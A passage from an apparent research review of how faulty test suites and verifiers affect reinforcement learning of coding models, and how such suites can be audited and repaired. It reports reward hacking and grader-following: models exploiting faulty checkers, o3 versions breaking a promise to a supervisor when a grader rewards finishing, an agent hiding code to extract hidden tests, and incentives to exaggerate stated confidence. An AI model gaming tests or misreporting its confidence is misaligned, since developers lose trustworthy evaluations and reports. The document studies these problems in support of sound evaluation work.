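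The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, training levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side, there were fewer false passes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False fails did less damage. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered after a delay. A coding model could get around the Pylint test in the same way only if it sometimes named its function get_annotation by chance, since training cannot reinforce output the model never produces.

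Nobody asked these models for their confidence, but a model rewarded for accurate self-assessment would do best by stating 100% once every answer contained "python", because every answer would then pass. Measured against the checker, its calibration would look perfect even though 99.4% of its answers were wrong. No single word passes a hidden test suite, but hard-coding the example from an issue would work in much the same way if the suite tested nothing else.

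Confidence may also be easier to distort than behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. With such a trigger, a self-assessment reward would still favour stating 50% confidence in an answer the model knew was wrong.

A similar difference appears when a sound checker is used occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. If a model were rewarded for the accuracy of its stated confidence, getting one label in ten from a sound checker would lower the best confidence to report for a wrong answer that triggers the faulty checker's error only from 100% to 90%.

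### Random errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also uses MBPP, but with errors that a model cannot predict. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. They then flipped 10% of the test results at random, in four patterns.

| Results that flip together | Best score on validation tasks |
|---|---|
| None (no errors) | 0.900 |
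| All results for all attempts in a group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for all attempts in a group | 0.893 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 |
| None (each result flips separately) | 0.854 |

Flipping a whole group reverses its ranking. One update in ten then pushes in exactly the wrong direction, so the average update still points the right way but at 80% of its strength. Flipping single attempts can put a broken program above working ones in the same group, which seems to do more harm, although most of these settings had only two runs.

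With whole-group flips, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the error-free runs at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The true losses could be larger, given the uncertainty in these measurements. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

This tolerance does not extend to confidence reports, as with the constant error rates discussed earlier. If 20% of pass-or-fail labels flip, the report that earns the most reward on average for code that certainly works is 80%, regardless of which labels flip together.

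The paper also replaced the tests with a language model as the judge, which read each program and predicted which tests the program would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652, even as the judge's scores for the model's training attempts rose. Each judge was used in only one run, and the paper does not establish why training with the smaller one went so badly.

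A self-assessment reward trains a model to do something very close to predicting test results from code. The smaller judge's failure is a reason not to replace running tests with a model's trained confidence, at least until someone has checked how accurate that confidence stays when another model trains against it.

### Why false passes can cost more than false fails

With the same amount of noise, training can suffer more when most test errors are false passes (incorrect code that passes) than when most are false fails (correct code that fails). Rad and colleagues trained a model on Python tasks with J, the gap between the pass rates of correct and incorrect code, set to 0.3. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 14.6% when most errors were false passes and 16.0% when most were false fails, compared with 20.8% without errors.

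A formula from Rad and colleagues suggests one explanation. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so correct code has an average advantage of J/σ over incorrect code. Suppose a model solves 15% of its tasks. If all the tests' errors are false passes, 74.5% of its attempts pass, σ is 0.44 and the advantage is 0.69. If the errors are all false fails, only 4.5% pass, σ is 0.21 and the advantage is 1.45. The few attempts that pass are all correct, and training strongly reinforces each one.

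This holds only while the model fails most of its tasks. At a 95% success rate, false fails are the more harmful error under the same formula. The formula also leaves out group size. With a 4.5% pass rate, about 69% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass, and the model learns nothing from them.

Damani and colleagues left out the division in their confidence training. Without it, the asymmetry should largely disappear, because each kind of error shifts the reported confidence in proportion to its own rate.

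### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. On a task that turns questions into database queries, models trained on data with real annotation mistakes did 5–12% worse. Several earlier studies had found that models could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang showed that the supposedly wrong training data contained correct answers, which they removed for their mathematics comparison.

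Gupta and Joshi took their wrong labels for mathematics from a model's own wrong answers. They report that the average loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Labels like these probably do more damage than random flips because they reward mistakes the model already tends to make.

Weak tests have the same property, as the untrained MBPP models showed, but unlike a wrong answer key, they still pass correct code. The Flipt tests require a faulty operator, so they reject correct code and pass faulty code. If a model misunderstands the operator in the same way and states 90% confidence, its code is labeled correct, and the self-assessment reward gives it no reason to reconsider.

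### What separates the harmless errors from the harmful ones

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results agree once one separates the kinds of error. The last column of this table is an inference, because the experiments did not train the models' stated confidence.

| Kind of error | Effect on a model trained with the task reward | Likely effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | Reports move away from 0% and 100% |
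| False passes that the model can trigger | Plateau or collapse | Near certainty about broken code |
| Persistent errors that the model cannot trigger | Little effect or gradual loss | Too much or too little confidence on tasks it learns to recognise |

Where an error belongs in the table also depends on the model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four cheated rarely or not at all. A larger model than those in the MBPP experiment might also learn to exploit weak tests deliberately.

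The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training with faulty verification in agentic tasks. Researchers have audited the tests for repository tasks, which matter most here, but have not measured the effect of training on the faulty ones. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to find a way to trigger a pass, so the mild MBPP result may not carry over to them.

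### Do models learn to follow the grader?

If faulty labels do teach a model to forecast test results, training should make its behaviour depend more on what it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

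Researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotes in code and company leaders who prefer single quotes. For the other, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy then uses more double quotes than the second, the model is following the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations and three such style choices, later versions followed the grader more. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and company leaders, with no grader, the results changed much less over training.

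The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needed to finish the task. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This makes it more plausible that a heavily trained model, when asked whether its code works, would report whether the grader will accept it. But Højmark and colleagues did not ask the model for its confidence or vary the quality of the labels. When the labels are right, predicting the grader's verdict and judging the code earn the same reward, so even perfect tests could produce a model that predicts the verdict. The rise during o3's training therefore can't be attributed to faulty tests. The evidence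 also comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

A second comparison in the paper comes closer. It used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. With the documents about code style, the grader's influence on one choice rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. There were no copies trained for just as long on tests they couldn't edit, so the effect of the false passes can't be separated from the effect of more training.

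Large models may also be better than the MBPP models at detecting weaknesses in a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less exploitable training environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. They also cite METR's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

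These results support one part of the claim, that training can make a model attend to its grader. They do not show that label errors cause this attention, or that this attention changes the confidence a model states.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one coding model on the same repository tasks, after people had audited and repaired the hidden suites. Every copy would get its task reward from the full suite, so that all of them learned to write code equally well. Only the labels that score confidence would differ:

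- **Sound labels** come from the full suite.
- **Weakened labels** come from the same suite without the tests for one kind of bug, such as mishandled empty inputs.
- **Random labels** come from the full suite, except that broken code passes at random, as often as it does under the weakened labels.

The prompt would always ask for the probability that the code does what the issue requires. The confidence reward should apply only to the confidence statement, as in the method of Ma and colleagues. Otherwise, the weakened labels could also change the code the model writes. Different runs should remove tests for different kinds of bug, in case one kind is unusually easy to spot.

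Suppose that a fifth of broken submissions contain only the kind of bug whose tests are missing, and that all of these pass the weakened suite. For code that the model knows is broken, the best reports are then:

| Labels | Code with the untested kind of bug | Other broken code |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0% | 0% |
| Weakened, if the model can tell the bugs apart | 100% | 0% |
| Weakened, if it cannot | 20% | 20% |
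| Random | 20% | 20% |

The researchers would then measure the models' confidence on new, private tasks, using the full test suites to identify broken code. Reviewers who did not know which labels a model had trained on would check a random sample of passes and failures. The main result would be how much more confidence models trained on weakened labels have in broken code than models trained on sound labels, measured separately for the untested kind of bug and for other broken code. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 30 points, 200 broken submissions of each kind from each arm would give each comparison a 90% margin of error of about 5 points. Attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another, so the experiment would need more than 200 submissions of each kind per arm to reach that margin.

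A smaller pilot could add a confidence statement to the MBPP experiment, which already has two test suites and a review that separates real bugs from faults in the extra tests. It would show whether small models respond to the labels at all, but not what agents do in a repository.

A finding of no effect would be informative only if the training had worked. Models trained on correct labels would have to be less confident in code with the untested kind of bug than in working code, which would show that they can detect the bug. Models trained on random labels would have to become more confident in broken code, which would show that they had trained long enough to learn the label errors.

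If both conditions held and weakened labels raised confidence equally for all broken code, the models would have learned how often the tests err but not which bugs they miss. If confidence in both kinds of broken code stayed within 5 points of its level under sound labels, that would refute the claim that weakened labels teach a model to predict the test results, at least for that model and length of training.

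## Can a confident model's disagreement with the tests expose bad tests?

Accurate labels require people to audit the test suites, and few developers can afford to have someone check every submission. Auditors can start with the submissions where the model's stated confidence conflicts with the test result. The hidden tests may be too strict if the model is very sure of code that fails them, or too weak if it doubts code that passes.

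A model may give a working Pylint patch a 95% chance of being correct, and the patch may still fail the hidden tests because of a function name. If a model gives the SymPy patch with the disabled check a 5% chance, that patch still passes. In both cases the model is right and the tests are wrong. But an overconfident model also often gives high ratings to its own buggy code, which then fails, and an underconfident one gives low ratings to correct code that passes. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tests are wrong.

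*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) takes the same view of disagreements between models. It treats a disagreement as a strong reason to look, but agreement as only weak evidence because models share training data. In its migration tests, a second model disagreed with the first on one unit, which exposed an accepted translation that was silently wrong. Confidence also helps, at least on text. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when models disagreed with crowd workers' labels, the models were right more often as their confidence rose.

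### From a disagreement to a finding

A developer could run the audit like this:

1. **Collect several attempts at each task,** from more than one model if possible, each with a stated confidence.
2. **Rank the disagreements.** List fails from the highest confidence down and passes from the lowest up, then group them by task. If twelve confident attempts fail because of the same missing function name, one review can settle all twelve.
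3. **Name the case.** An auditing model states the exact input or requirement in dispute. For the SymPy patch, this is the point (I, 1), which Point2D should reject.
4. **Run the case** on the submission, the old code and the gold patch.
5. **Let a person decide,** after reading the issue and the nearby code.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, requires evidence for every fault the auditor finds in a patch. The auditor must write a test, run it on that patch, save the output, quote the clause of the task that requires the behaviour, and explain why the original tests missed the fault. Requiring a quoted clause is a good defence against invented requirements, but it may be too narrow for regressions. Nothing in the SymPy issue requires Point2D to keep rejecting imaginary coordinates. That requirement comes from the existing code, which should also count as evidence.

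Finding an input that exposes a bug is often the hardest step. *VIBEPASS* (2026) told models that a program had a bug and asked for a test that exposed it. On average, they wrote a valid input 86.4% of the time but a test that revealed the bug only 61.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 79.8% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 26.0%. A model's doubt can therefore be justified even if it can't produce a failing example. Forcing the stronger models to write a test when they were unsure sometimes made their results worse, so an auditing model should be free to answer that it can't find a failing example.

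The new test can also be wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write automatic checkers for other agents' work. The finished checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. In the MBPP experiment, fewer than half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests had real bugs. If a patch that had passed fails a new test, the reviewer should question the test as well as the patch.

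### How much reviewing does confidence save?

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 submissions are correct, with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10. The confidence figures that follow are also invented.

| Result | Correct code | Incorrect code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Fail | 60 | 340 | 400 |

If reviewers pick fails at random, 15% of those they check will be false fails. Suppose the model was at least 95% confident in its code for 40 of the 60 false fails and 85 of the 340 true fails. Reviewers who check only those 125 submissions find 40 false fails, or 32%. They would need to check about 267 random fails to find as many. The targeted review misses the other 20 false fails, where the model was less sure of its working code.

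Finding the 60 false passes requires a separate search, through the passes to which the model gave less than 50%. If those included 24 of the false passes and 72 of the 540 true ones, a quarter of the passes searched would be false, compared with a tenth of all passes.

These savings depend on how well the model's confidence separates working code from broken code. In the example, the model is highly confident in 67% of the working code that failed the tests and in 25% of the broken code, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 among failing patches. Measured AUROCs for coding agents range from 0.51 to 0.83, but they cover all patches, and working and broken code may be harder to tell apart among patches that fail.

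An overconfident model can send reviewers too many submissions that rightly failed. If it gave at least 95% confidence to 57 of the 60 false fails and 306 of the 340 true fails, reviewers would have 363 submissions to check, and only 16% would be false fails. A higher cutoff shortens the list, but it raises the share of false fails only if the model gives higher confidence to working code than to broken code.

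### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit began with an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, including records of how the attempts failed, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI does not mention asking the models for their confidence. A capable model's failures are a less precise sign of bad tests than its confident failures, because they also include attempts that the model would have rated as likely to fail.

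Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked inside each task's repository. They could run the tests, read nearby code to see whether it resolved an ambiguity, and look for common causes of failure across attempts. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement.

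In the second review, five software engineers examined each task. They each formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. Had they seen it first, a plausible explanation from an agent could have steered all five towards the same conclusion. The engineers assigned a category and a severity to each fault, and escalated disagreements and uncertain cases.

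The engineers' categories overlapped with those the agents flagged in 74% of cases. The engineers more often gave a task several labels. They also named low test coverage far more often than the agents did, possibly because the agents studied failed attempts, which draw attention to tests that reject code rather than to tests that are missing.

The engineers' most common label for every flagged task was something other than "not broken." This may be because the filter was accurate, but reviewers who see only flagged tasks may also expect to find faults. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by mixing some of the 445 unflagged tasks into the review, which would also have shown how many faults the filter missed.

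People still need to check the findings of other auditing agents. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that must cite a file for every finding. Reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 serious findings on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had read records of agents' attempts, and 73% of 56 findings on 12 benchmarks where it had read only the task files. The auditor also found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently set out to fix.

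Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had two models scan transcripts for several kinds of fault, including unclear requirements for the answer, a common cause of false fails. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the cases with unclear requirements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 45%. Counting a flag from either model raised the share to 61%, but the published scores imply that only about 30% of those flags were right. These estimates are rough because people confirmed few cases. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) warns that the labels its auditor attaches to findings are "not calibrated probabilities" and still need an expert's decision.

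VentureBeat reports that Datacurve used a judge model to audit SWE-Bench Pro and found that the benchmark's verdicts were wrong on about a third of the attempts. Unless people settled each disagreement, that third also includes the judge model's mistakes.

### Finding label errors with confident learning

Machine-learning researchers have a general method for this kind of search. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare a model's predicted probabilities with the labels in a dataset to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Applied to test results, it would work like this:

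1. Average the model's confidence over all submissions that passed. A failed submission with at least that much confidence is a suspected false fail.
2. Average the model's doubt, 1 − *c*, over all submissions that failed. A passed submission with at least that much doubt is a suspected false pass.
3. Count the suspects, scale the counts to match the number of passes and fails, and estimate how common each error is.
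4. Remove the most suspicious submissions, and train on the rest.

Using a model's average confidence levels as cutoffs offsets some of its overconfidence. Suppose a model averages 90% confidence on submissions that pass and 80% on those that fail. A fail is then suspect if the model's confidence was 90% or higher, and a pass is suspect if it was 80% or lower, even though at 80% the model still thinks the code will probably work.

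The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong varies widely. In Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), crowd workers checked labels that the method had flagged in ten image, text and audio datasets. On average, 51% were wrong, with a range from 15% for a set of handwritten digits to 90% for a set of sound clips. For *Wake Vision* (2024), an image dataset, only 12% to 16% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the researchers concluded that the process still needed people.

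Such checks miss the errors that the method never flags. Larson and Leach (2026) could count these errors in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* because their review covered all 400,000 documents in a collection of scanned pages. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Confident learning underestimated the error rate by a factor of two to six, and with its default settings it found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels.

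Applications to code have mostly dealt with labels that mark code as vulnerable to attack. *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024) used confident learning to clean such labels. It had no true labels to compare them with, so it could measure only whether cleaning improved the resulting predictor, not whether it removed the right labels. A related method in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) raised the share of vulnerabilities that a predictor caught by up to 23.4%.

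*Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) comes closer to software tests. It trains a classifier on test cases that a person has labelled as passing or failing. To check one label, the method sets that test case aside, makes a slightly altered copy and adds the copy to the training data with the label the classifier predicts. It then retrains the classifier and has it classify the original case. The method repeats this many times and treats the label as suspect if the classifier's predictions often differ from it. None of these studies applies the idea to the results of hidden repository suites.

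Hidden suites make that harder in two ways. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on whether the code is correct, but a weak suite passes a particular bug every time it appears. The method also needs predictions from a model that did not train on the labels it is checking. A developer can meet this condition by training on some tasks and predicting the rest, but all attempts at a task need to be in the same group. Otherwise, the model could learn the suite's error from one attempt and repeat it on another.

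The second problem is especially serious for a model trained with a self-assessment reward. If the training works, the model learns to forecast the suite's results, including its predictable mistakes. It might rate the faulty SymPy patch at 5% before training and 95% afterwards, which would remove the disagreement that could have exposed the weak test. Northcutt and colleagues similarly found that larger image models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. It is therefore best to look for disagreements before this training, or with a model that has not been through it.

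### Errors that every model misses

Suppose the programmer who wrote the tests overlooked even-length lists, and the models' assessments don't account for them either. The models rate the buggy median function at 95% and it passes the suite, so the audit doesn't include it.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models tended to share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These questions had a few fixed options, whereas code can go wrong in many more ways, so models may share fewer bugs.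 But the three Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested all missed many of the wrong Django patches.

The legal study also shows why a developer shouldn't settle disagreements between models by majority vote. The majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. With code, an objection that names an input is easy to check, so reviewers should run that input even if only one model objects.

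Developers can also search for weak tests without relying on a model's doubts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues remove part of the gold patch and check whether the tests fail. On 36 of 106 tasks from Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, they found that the gold patch still got full marks with one block of changes missing. Some of those blocks may not have affected what the task asked for, so a person still has to judge each case.

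### Correcting only the fails

A developer who corrects only confident fails, which are attractive to audit because each one comes with an error message, can make the label errors more lopsided. In the example with 1,000 submissions, 60 false passes and 60 false fails cancel out, so the pass rate equals the true success rate of 60%. Correcting the 40 confident false fails cuts the number of wrong labels from 120 to 80 but raises the pass rate to 64%. Training would then favour an average confidence 4 points too high.

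The choice of cases also affects which faults an audit finds. Audits that start from failures, like OpenAI's in February, tend to find strict tests, while the random sample in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* turned up more lenient ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that its auditors reviewed 150 failed runs, so they could estimate how often a recorded failure was wrong but not how often a recorded success was.

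A random comparison sample fixes much of this. Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, then weighted each result by the number of records it represented. In the example, reviewers could check all 125 confident fails and a random 55 of the other 275. They would expect to find 40 false fails in the first group and about 4 in the second. Each of those 4 represents five submissions, so the estimated total is 40 + 20 = 60. The sample is small enough that they might easily find between 1 and 7 instead of 4, which would put the estimate between 45 and 75. They would also need a random sample of passes.

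Reviewers can also stop once a large enough sample contains no confirmed faults. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 such records are enough to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, if reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the records they check.

### Why a model should not influence its own label

The simplest way to use disagreement would be to skip the reviewers and change a fail to a pass whenever the model is at least 95% confident. In training, this would reward the model for overstating its confidence. Broken code rated at 95% would earn a combined reward of 1.9975, while the same code honestly rated at 10% would earn 0.99.

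Even with a perfect reviewer, the model has an incentive to exaggerate its confidence if that confidence decides which fails get reviewed. Suppose *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10 again, and the model thinks its code has a 70% chance of being correct. Without a review, the code has a 67.5% chance of passing, and a model that honestly forecasts 67.5% gets an average combined reward of 1.456. Now suppose reviewers check every fail where the model stated 95% or above, and correct all the false ones before the model gets its reward. Stating 95% raises the chance of passing to 74.5% and the average reward to 1.513. The model loses some reward for accuracy by exaggerating, but it gains more from having false fails corrected.

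The developer should therefore not use the trained model's confidence to decide which labels to check. A separate auditing model can rate the submitted code instead, without seeing the stated confidence or the closing report, because training could otherwise reward reports that persuade the auditor. The auditor's notes will describe the hidden tests, so the developer must keep them out of the training data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues add a second agent that challenges each finding, and they confirm findings by running code.

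A model auditing the tests should not be able to change a label by itself, however confident it is. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang warn of the pitfalls of repeated relabelling, and a training loop would be especially vulnerable to them. If each round's labels came from a model trained on the previous round's, an early mistake could come to be treated as correct.

Once a person has confirmed a fault with a case that others can rerun, the developer can repair the suite and regrade every attempt at that task, including those nobody flagged. A working Pylint patch would then pass whether the model had rated it at 95% or 40%.

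## How can hidden test suites be repaired or replaced?

After an audit finds a faulty suite, a developer can drop the task, rewrite its description or change its tests. Rewriting the description helps when the tests are too strict. For example, a working patch can pass once the Pylint issue includes the name get_annotation. A weak suite needs new tests. Writing them by hand for thousands of tasks is expensive, so researchers have used language models to write them.

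### Writing tests that reject plausible wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* describes a procedure in which GPT-5 strengthens the suites of SWE-bench Verified:

1. **Write new tests.** GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests, including unusual cases.
2. **Loosen them.** It looks for tests tied to details of the gold patch, such as an exact error message, and makes them more general.
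3. **Cover the affected code.** A program finds the lines in the same function or class that influence the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
4. **Create plausible wrong patches.** GPT-5 alters the gold patch so that it contains a subtle fault but still passes the original tests. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it still behaves like the gold patch.
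5. **Run the altered patches.** If a wrong one passes, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent one fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The wrong patches matter because a test can run a line without checking it properly. Suppose the correct median function averages the two middle values of an even-length list. A test on [2, 2] runs the averaging line, but a buggy function that also returns 2 will pass. Someone who starts from the buggy function will look for an input that exposes it, such as [1, 2, 3, 4]. The results fit this explanation. The first tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks, covering more lines raised the number to 198, and adding the wrong patches raised it to 251.

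The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The procedure cost about $5 per strengthened task.

If all these rejections are correct and every patch that failed the original tests is wrong, then *a* is about 36% for these agents. The estimate from Wang and colleagues' patches was lower, at 13%, partly because their agents passed less often.

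Some of the rejections may be wrong, though. When the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found that 53 still had new tests tied to the gold patch, despite the loosening in steps 2 and 5. They corrected those tests before reporting the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. A few of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

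One Django task shows how hard this is to judge. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original test uses a text password, and a new test uses other types, such as a number. The gold patch converts the password to text, and the new test rejects 25 patches that don't. Whether that is fair depends on whether Django users can rely on numeric passwords, which don't appear in *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the issue.

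### Why every new test must pass the gold patch

Many model-written tests are broken. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) describes a repair loop for suites that had accepted wrong patches. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to reject those patches, and a gate discarded any test that the gold patch failed. The gold patch failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some of these tests imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

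Without the gate, a single such test would do more harm than the gap it was meant to close. All correct code for that task would fail, so a model would earn the most reward by stating 0% confidence whatever it wrote. If a developer added three ungated tests and each had a 61.9% chance of failing the gold patch, the patch would pass all three only about 6% of the time.

A new test must do more than accept the gold patch, because a test that checks nothing also accepts it. Rajan first relied on a language model to judge whether each new test would reject the wrong patch, and reported that the loop had repaired 9 of 11 tasks. In later versions of the paper, Rajan ran the tests instead. Three of the 11 tasks had never accepted a wrong patch, and running the tests confirmed repairs in only two of the other eight. Some of the failures occurred because a file mix-up led the loop to write tests against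 the wrong set of patches. But the model's judgment that a gated test would reject a wrong patch was also incorrect in 16 of the 42 cases that running the test could check.

The loop did much better once each test also had to fail on the wrong patch. Rajan confirmed that 324 passing patches in a public training set were wrong, and the loop produced a working test for 290 of them.

### What the gold-patch gate lets through

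A test that calls get_annotation passes on the Pylint gold patch. It fails on the old code and on any wrong patch without a function of that name, so it can meet every condition so far. But it also fails on working patches that use another name. The gate checks a test against only one correct solution, so it can't show whether the test would pass on a different one.

A developer can check this by running each new test on several other working patches. If a test wrongly fails 55% of working patches, five independently written ones have only a 2% chance of all passing. If it wrongly fails 10%, all five would pass 59% of the time, and the flaw would go unnoticed. The people or models that write these patches should not have seen the gold patch, and someone has to confirm, without relying on the suite under repair, that the patches work.

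The gate also fails when the gold patch is wrong. In the Flipt task, the gold patch would fail a correct test of the "is not one of" operator, so the gate would discard the test. Among the training tasks that Liu and colleagues audited, the language model classified 926 gold patches (5%) as not fully fixing the issue. A developer should give such tasks a new reference solution or drop them.

### What 404 hours of human repair left behind

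To repair SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review the 200 tasks that the audits had flagged. The review took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. When one engineer revised a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

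This is a good check for overly strict tests because it supplies a working patch from someone who doesn't know the gold patch's details. It does not detect weak tests. The engineers added almost no tests of their own, and the team discarded 33 tasks whose tests were insufficient.

Many suites were still weak after the repair. For 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 search for wrong patches that pass the suite, and it found one for 23 tasks. Each wrong patch failed a new test that the gold patch passes. For another 35 tasks, a patch passed the suite but the checks could not settle whether it was correct. The repair therefore probably reduced false fails more than false passes.

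Such counts depend heavily on which model searches for wrong patches. The first version of Rajan's audit reported a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.6% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which is apparently the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite. The latest version lowers this to 22.4%, because on three tasks the only patches that passed were the correct fix. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Sonnet 4, the figure rises to 57.8%. A stricter count, which includes only patches that fail on a case the issue describes, is 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

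Agents that are only trying to solve the task submit far fewer wrong patches. Rajan also had language models check passing attempts from three public training sets, and they judged between 2% and 7% of the attempts to be wrong. These lower figures better indicate how often a model will encounter false passes early in training. The search results show how many more it could find if training rewarded finding them.

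### Do stronger tests produce better models?

The nearest evidence for repository tasks comes from Liu and colleagues, who had a language model strengthen the tests for 5,351 training tasks on which a plausible wrong patch had passed. Each new check had to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour. The gold patch had to pass the new suite, and the old code had to fail it.

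Often the model only needed to tighten an existing test. One test used `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list because Python treats the 1 as an error message, not as the expected length. The new version checks the list's exact contents.

Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. The copy trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps.

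A developer who looked only at the training results would have chosen the worse model, the copy with the original tests. By step 250, that copy had passed 40.9% of its tasks on all eight attempts in a group, compared with 29.0% for the copy with strengthened tests.

This effect is larger than in the MBPP experiment, where weak tests did no measurable harm. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues chose only tasks whose suites they had found to be weak, while the MBPP audit flagged fewer than a third of its tasks. Chance could also have contributed, since most of the paper's comparisons use a single training run. The researchers did not measure stated confidence, but stronger tests should also improve its labels, as long as they don't reject much working code.

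Poor tests can be worse than none. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one model write tests from the issue and another revise its patch until the tests passed. The tests had to fail on the old code, but there was no gold-patch gate, since a developer fixing a new bug has no gold patch. Only the source of the tests differed:

| Source of the tests | Tests that fail on the old code and pass the gold patch | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified |
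|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |

The repair model could see these test results while it worked, so the tests were not hidden. The experiment still shows how a model can make its code worse by trying to satisfy a bad test. Training the repair model as well raised the score to 72.6%.

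Tao and colleagues rewarded their test-writing model partly for telling correct patches from incorrect ones, using up to eight patches per task. That is a better target than the gold patch alone, but the labels came from the official suites, so the model could still learn to repeat the suites' mistakes.

### Graders that don't run the code

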